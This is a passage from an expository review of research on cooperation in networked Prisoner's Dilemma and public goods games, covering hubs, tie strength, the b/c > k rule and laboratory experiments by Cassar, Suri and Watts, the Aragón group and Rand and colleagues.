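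The best network in Gianetto and Heydari's comparison consisted of small, fully connected groups joined by few ties. Each tie added between groups, placed so that it created no new triangles, raised average cooperation by about 1 per cent, measured against the fully connected network. Groups joined by few ties thus kept their advantage under a way of counting income that removed the hubs' advantage.

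A cost for maintaining ties has a similar effect. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, supposes that each player bears a cost for every tie, whatever the two players do. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the cost lowers every payoff equally and changes nothing. On a network with hubs, it can reverse who copies whom. Without the cost, a cooperating hub with ten cooperators among its 50 neighbours earns 10, and a defector whose only neighbour is the hub earns 1.5. At a cost of 0.25 per tie, the hub earns −2.5 and the defector 1.25. Masuda found that even a fairly small cost removes the advantage of networks with hubs.

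The cost of cooperating can also be set in a way that favours hubs. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* uses public goods games between pairs of players, in which the pool is multiplied by a factor F. Simulations on scale-free networks of 1,000 players compared cooperators who make a full contribution in every game with cooperators who split one contribution among all their neighbours. Cooperation did far better when they split the contribution.

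Dividing a single contribution among neighbours helps hubs most. At F = 1.6, a cooperator gets back 0.8 of every 1 it contributes. A hub that contributes 1 to each of its 50 neighbours therefore loses 10 compared with defecting. If it divides a single contribution of 1 among them, it loses only 0.2, so it would gain little by defecting.

The right version depends on the situation. Someone who publishes useful software does the work once however many people use it, whereas someone who helps friends move house has to do more work for each friend. People also may not copy high earners at all, and *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* reports an experiment in which hubs did not increase cooperation.

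### Weaker ties to hubs

Exact theory also usually averages payoffs, and under weak selection hubs tend to raise the critical ratio b*, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs in the donation game. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, derive an approximation that shows why:

b* ≈ (N − 2η) / (NR − 2η).

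N is the number of players, and R is the chance that a random walk on the network is back where it started after two steps. η is the mean squared number of neighbours divided by the square of the mean number of neighbours. η equals 1 if everyone has the same number of neighbours and grows as hubs get larger. The paper prints an extra N in the denominator, but the form given here follows from the paper's starting inequality and reproduces the exact formula for networks where everyone has k neighbours.

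If all ties have equal strength, R is one divided by the average number of neighbours, however the ties are arranged. Hubs then affect b* only through η. For 100 players with four neighbours on average, the formula gives a b* of 4.3 if everyone has exactly four neighbours, and 4.6 if the network is scale-free with η = 2.07.

Ties of unequal strength can raise R, and Wang and colleagues looked for strengths that do so. They set the strength of each tie to one divided by the product of the two players' numbers of neighbours. A tie between two players with two neighbours each has a strength of 1/4, and a tie between two hubs with 20 neighbours each, 1/400. Tie strength here determines both how much a game counts in a player's average and how likely the player is to copy that neighbour.

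Suppose two players are tied to each other and each also has a tie to a hub with 20 neighbours. With equal ties, each has half its interactions with the other, and a walk that starts at one of them returns there after two steps 28 per cent of the time. With the new strengths, 91 per cent of their interactions are with each other, and the walk returns 83 per cent of the time if all the hubs' neighbours are in the same position. The two players are now nearly an isolated pair, so a cooperator's help mostly goes to someone likely to share its strategy.

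These strengths make ties to hubs weak in the sociological sense, although they may be the only ties joining different parts of the network. In simulations with 100 players and equal ties, thresholds were higher the more players differed in their number of neighbours. The new strengths reversed this ranking, so that the networks with the greatest differences had the lowest thresholds, below that of a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

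Wang and colleagues applied the formula to nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players. The share of networks on which a large enough benefit favours cooperation rose from 79 to 87 per cent. The threshold also fell on all 13 real networks they tried, including email, Facebook and collaboration networks.

On the karate club network, which has 34 members and about 4.5 ties per member, b* fell from 7.35 to 3.68. Wang and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations on this network to see which ties joined two cooperators after 200 steps. These were mostly ties between members with few friends, and they became more common under the new strengths. Ties between the club's hubs rarely joined two cooperators.

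## Experiments with people on networks

The simulations and the exact theory assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. To test whether people do this, researchers seat them at computers, connect each person to a few anonymous neighbours and pay them according to their earnings in the game. In most experiments, as in the models, each player makes one choice per round that applies to all their neighbours.

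### Local, small-world and random networks

In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, Cassar (2007) had groups of 18 people play for 80 rounds, with four neighbours each on average. Some groups played on a ring, some on a ring with a few rewired ties, and some on a random network. Two cooperators earned 4 each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. This is a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, with 1 added to every payoff.

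Cooperation fell to between 20 and 30 per cent in the last rounds on all three networks, according to the survey *Networks in the laboratory* (Choi, Gallo and Kariv, 2015). In Cassar's own summary, average cooperation was lower on the small worlds than on the ring or the random network, though Choi and colleagues describe this result the other way round. Abramson and Kuperman had also found lower cooperation on small worlds in simulations with four neighbours.

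The dip is weak evidence, though, because Cassar ran only about three games on each network. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, object that a group that starts with more cooperation tends to keep its lead, so adding up 80 rounds exaggerates an early difference. The gap at the end was about as large as in the first 20 rounds. This does not rule out a real dip, because 20 rounds is long enough for a network to have some effect. The statistical link between cooperation and clustering also disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between sessions.

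With only 18 players, the networks also differed little in path length. The average path was between 2.03 and 2.67 steps on all of them, so rewiring could shorten it much less than on a large ring.

Cassar also had people play a coordination game. Players on small-world networks were the most likely to choose the option that pays everyone more. She suggests that high clustering and short paths together bring a group to equilibrium fastest, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that equilibrium is defection.

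### Groups with and without ties between them

Suri and Watts ran their games online with 24 players, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. For every point contributed, the contributor got back 0.4 and each neighbour received 0.4, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the neighbours gained 2 in total. Only direct neighbours benefited, so this public goods game works like a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3.3. Players saw what their neighbours contributed but not what they earned.

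The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network. The three between them were two pairs of joined groups, a ring of four groups, and a "small world" made by randomly swapping some of the ring's ties. Joining groups replaced ties inside them with ties between them, and the clustering coefficients imply that two ties connected each pair of neighbouring groups. Comparing the separate groups with the ring therefore comes close to a test of weak ties.

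In 23 games, average contributions fell in much the same way on all five networks and did not differ significantly between them in any round. By the end, over 80 per cent of players contributed nothing.

The exact theory would not have predicted cooperation on any of these networks. Selection never favours cooperation in a separate group of six. The formula for equal numbers of neighbours gives a critical ratio b* of 25 for two joined groups and 7.9 for each of the connected networks of 24, all far above 3.3. The threshold is the same for the ring of groups, the small world and the random network, so the formula would not predict a difference between those three even at a higher ratio.

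In a further 30 games, Suri and Watts placed four computer-controlled players in each network, so that each person had about one as a neighbour, and had all four contribute either everything or nothing. People gave more beside players who contributed everything and less beside those who contributed nothing, so they were conditional cooperators. The effect was about as large on the random network as in the separate groups. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike, but this lowered contributions beside a defector as readily as it raised them beside a cooperator.

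Suri and Watts then ran 20 games with the generous computer players side by side in two pairs. People next to two of them gave more than people next to none but less than people next to one, apparently because many saw so much generosity as a chance to free ride. People two steps from the computer players gave slightly less than players in the same positions had given when everyone was human. Cooperation did not spread beyond direct neighbours, much as one long tie to a cooperator converts only a single defector under the "imitate the best" rule.

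The players came from a standing panel of 152 people, many of whom played repeatedly. Suri and Watts found that people who had played as many as 40 games contributed about as much as newcomers. Watts and co-authors (2016) later analysed 571 experiments over two years and found that experienced players became less generous, especially towards the end of a game. A panel like this may therefore contribute less than newcomers would.

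### A lattice and a network with hubs

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether hubs increase cooperation. The researchers recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where players had between two and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0, which is the temptation version with b = 1.43.

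The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time. With fixed neighbours, cooperation began at about 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 and then fell slowly to about 30, following nearly the same course on both networks. With changing neighbours, cooperation started low and stayed low. Because that part always came second, its low start could reflect what the students had already learned rather than the loss of fixed neighbours.

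The researchers showed the students only their neighbours' earnings per tie, so that nobody could guess how many neighbours anyone had. In simulations, hubs lose their advantage when payoffs are averaged this way. The experiment would therefore probably have shown no benefit from hubs even if the students had copied the highest earners they could see.

Cooperation showed no significant trend with a player's number of neighbours, but the network had so few hubs that their averages are imprecise. Each network was used for only one game, so the result is based on two groups, however many students were in them.

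### What people respond to

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected did not respond this way, and if anything cooperated less when more neighbours did. The researchers call this pattern *moody conditional cooperation*. Some students cooperated or defected in almost every round regardless of what their neighbours did.

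The largest gap in earnings per tie between cooperators and defectors in a student's neighbourhood did not predict what the student did next. To check that students were really responding to their neighbours, the researchers reassigned the students' records to random positions in the network a million times. After this reshuffling, neighbours' choices no longer predicted a student's next move, but the student's own last move still did.

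Grujić, Fosco and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010). People played for the same payoffs on a smaller lattice, with eight neighbours each, and cooperation also declined to a low level. Four of the researchers behind the Aragón experiment then built a model based on such behaviour in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). In the model, a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reached the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

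A rough calculation shows why the network matters so little to such players. Judging by the curves Spencer fitted to the 2010 data, a player who has just cooperated does so again with a probability of about 0.4 if no neighbour cooperated and 0.7 if all did. A player who has just defected cooperates about 0.2 of the time. Suppose that this last figure does not depend on the neighbours. If cooperators make up a share x of the population and are scattered at random, their share in the next round is

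x(0.4 + 0.3x) + 0.2(1 − x),

which settles at 28 per cent. If cooperators cluster, so that their neighbours cooperate 20 percentage points more often than defectors' neighbours do, it settles at 30 per cent. Even if every cooperator had only cooperating neighbours, it would reach just 40 per cent.

Earlier network experiments found cooperation of around 20 to 30 per cent, according to *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), well below the level in the simulations. These players would reach that level with or without clusters, because three in ten of them defect even when all their neighbours have just cooperated, so a cluster cannot last long.

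### When fixed networks kept cooperation stable

In 2014, Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had used payoffs too low for cooperators to benefit from clustering. They placed people on a ring and, after each round, told them what each neighbour had chosen and earned. A cooperator paid 10 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, 4 or 6.

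In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each student had two neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 6. Cooperation stayed high and stable when positions were fixed and declined when the researchers shuffled positions every round. The difference over the second half of the game was statistically significant, though not strongly, with a P value of 0.039 from 13 sessions.

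In the second experiment, 1,163 people played online in groups of about 24 for 15 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Rand and colleagues tried all nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours with a ratio of 2, 4 or 6. After an initial adjustment, cooperation held steady in the combinations where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling in the others. Cooperation also fell when the players' positions changed every round, even if the ratio was high enough. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the ratio itself, so larger benefits alone did not explain it.

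Clusters formed only where cooperation lasted, and there defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent in the other combinations. At those rates, a player inside a cluster cooperates for an average of about 20 rounds in a row, compared with seven.

The table compares the experiments. Rand and colleagues put different games on one scale with a formula that equals b/c for a donation game. For the temptation version, the formula is (b + 1)/(b − 1), which gives 5.7 for the Aragón game. The fourth column comes from the exact formula for b* in a population of the experiment's size.

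| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Ratio required by theory | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | fell to 20–30% |
| Suri and Watts, connected networks | 3.3 | 5 | 7.9 | fell, with most giving nothing by the end |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.7 | 8 | above 8 | fell to a low level |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.7 | 4 | 4.0 | fell from about 60% to 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 6 | 2 | 3 | high and stable |
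| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 or 6 | 2 | 2.2 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online, other six combinations | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2.2 to 11, always above the ratio used | kept falling |

Rand and colleagues put the ratio in Suri and Watts's game at 2.67 rather than 3.3, but both values are below five. Neither Cassar nor Suri and Watts showed players what their neighbours earned, so the players couldn't have copied high earners.

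The Aragón lattice is the one clear exception. Rand and colleagues point out that it was a single game and that younger players may experiment more. Experimenting breaks up clusters, which raises the ratio that cooperation needs. At the 5.1 per cent rate in their own data, players with four neighbours need a ratio of 4.99 instead of 4, so a somewhat higher rate could have put the threshold above 5.7.

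They list a second exception, an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, in which the players did not know the payoffs. But those groups had only 18 to 20 members, according to Choi and colleagues, and the exact theory requires a ratio of at least 6 for groups of that size. The experiment is therefore not an exception if the threshold accounts for group size.

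### How far this supports the b/c > k rule

Cooperation was stable when the condition derived by Ohtsuki and colleagues held, and declined when it did not. The experiment also reproduced the mechanism behind this condition, since cooperators kept the advantage of having cooperating neighbours only when positions were fixed.

The rule, however, concerns a takeover by a single cooperator. In the experiments by Rand and colleagues, players chose for themselves whether to cooperate, and many did at the start. The researchers measured whether the number of cooperators held steady for 15 or 50 rounds, and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors counted as success. The rule also assumes that players simply copy others, so it leaves out how long they expect the game to last, which affects cooperation in other experiments.

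People may also have arrived at the same threshold without copying anyone. With k neighbours, a cooperator pays kc and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so if b/c is above k, one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost. Rand and colleagues suggest that players might cooperate as long as they end up no worse off than if everyone had defected. This form of conditional cooperation would fit the Aragón data on how people respond to their neighbours better than imitation does.

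The result also does not show that triangles protect cooperation. The laboratory result and two of the three stable combinations online came from rings with two neighbours per player, which have no triangles. All the networks were rings without long ties. The theory implies that rewiring them would not change the threshold if everyone kept the same number of neighbours, but Rand and colleagues did not test this.

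### A threshold model of Suri and Watts's games

Spencer argues that Suri and Watts could not have seen clustering protect cooperation, as it did in her simulations, because too many of their players started by defecting. She applies the threshold rule from those simulations to their games, setting the threshold for cooperating at four of the five neighbours. About 45 per cent of their players contributed half their points or less in the first round, and she treats them as defectors.

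We can work out these numbers by hand for a separate group of six. If one player defects in the first round, each of the other five still has four cooperating neighbours and keeps cooperating, while the defector sees five cooperators and starts cooperating. If two defect, each of the four cooperators sees only three others, so they defect in the next round, and everyone defects in the round after that. Cooperation therefore survives only if at most one player defects in the first round. The chance of that is 16 per cent when 45 per cent of players defect at the start and 66 per cent when 20 per cent do.

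Spencer simulated each of the five networks 200 times and counted a game as collapsed if at most 30 per cent of players cooperated at the end.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Collapse, 45% defect at first | Collapse, 20% defect at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | 1.00 | 89.5% | 11% |
| Two pairs of joined groups | 0.80 | 91.5% | 11.5% |
| Ring of four groups | 0.60 | 94% | 21% |
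| Small world | 0.41 | 99.5% | 64.5% |
| Random | 0.09 | 99.5% | 72% |

At 45 per cent, cooperation nearly always collapses, so a few games per network could not reveal a difference between networks. At 20 per cent, the networks differ widely. Joining the groups in a ring does cooperation little harm, but the random ties of the small world triple the ring's risk of collapse. Weak ties make cooperation more fragile here, as in her other simulations.

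The model shows that Suri and Watts's results are compatible with a benefit from clustering, but it doesn't show that the benefit exists. Spencer chose the threshold to reproduce the collapse they saw and had not measured it in the players. She puts the chance of collapse in all 23 games at 28.8 per cent, so under the model at least one game would probably have avoided collapse. Suri and Watts did get unusually high contributions in two games on the ring of groups. They treated these as outliers and ran more games on that network, which Spencer criticises.

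Two of their findings do not fit a fixed threshold. People beside one generous computer player gave more, even though one neighbour in five is far below the threshold. People beside two gave less than people beside one, but under a fixed threshold an extra cooperating neighbour never makes a player less willing to cooperate.

Spencer also simulated moody players, who need more cooperating neighbours after defecting than after cooperating. Clustering protected cooperation among these players too, unless many of them were very generous. When a fifth of them were stingy and 30 per cent of all players started by defecting, cooperation on networks of 200 players collapsed unless the clustering coefficient was above about 0.7. In the Aragón experiment, the coefficient was 0 on the lattice and, by her estimate, at most 0.4 on the network with hubs. Between 35 and 40 per cent of the students defected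 in the first round, and she counts roughly 40 per cent as very stingy, so she would expect cooperation to collapse on both networks.

Spencer's model and the one built by the Aragón researchers assume similar behaviour but reach different conclusions about networks. With a firm threshold, a player inside a cooperative group always cooperates, so the group can survive. If that player defects three times in ten, as in the 2010 data, the group gradually breaks down however its members are connected. Rand and colleagues measured a defection rate of 5.1 per cent, which is much closer to Spencer's assumption and suggests that clustering is most likely to matter when the payoffs are high.

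### Experiments since 2020

No experiment published between 2020 and 2026 appears to test weak ties directly, by varying the number of ties between clusters on a fixed network and measuring cooperation. Recent work on networks mostly concerns other questions. For example, *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (2021) combines nine experiments on networks of at least ten people, and all nine vary what players know about each other's past behaviour.

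The closest experiment is *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members can prevent the emergence of political segregation in cooperative networks*, a 2023 study of cooperation across political groups. Participants started with 1,000 units and could send up to 50 to each neighbour in every round. The researchers doubled whatever participants sent, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. They tested whether reputation keeps groups from separating, so the results do not show how well people cooperate when researchers fix the number of ties between groups.

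Its players also chose separately for each neighbour, so they could stop helping a defector across a weak tie without abandoning the cooperators nearby. In all the fixed-network experiments above, players made a single choice for all their neighbours, so punishing a distant defector meant defecting against the whole cluster too.
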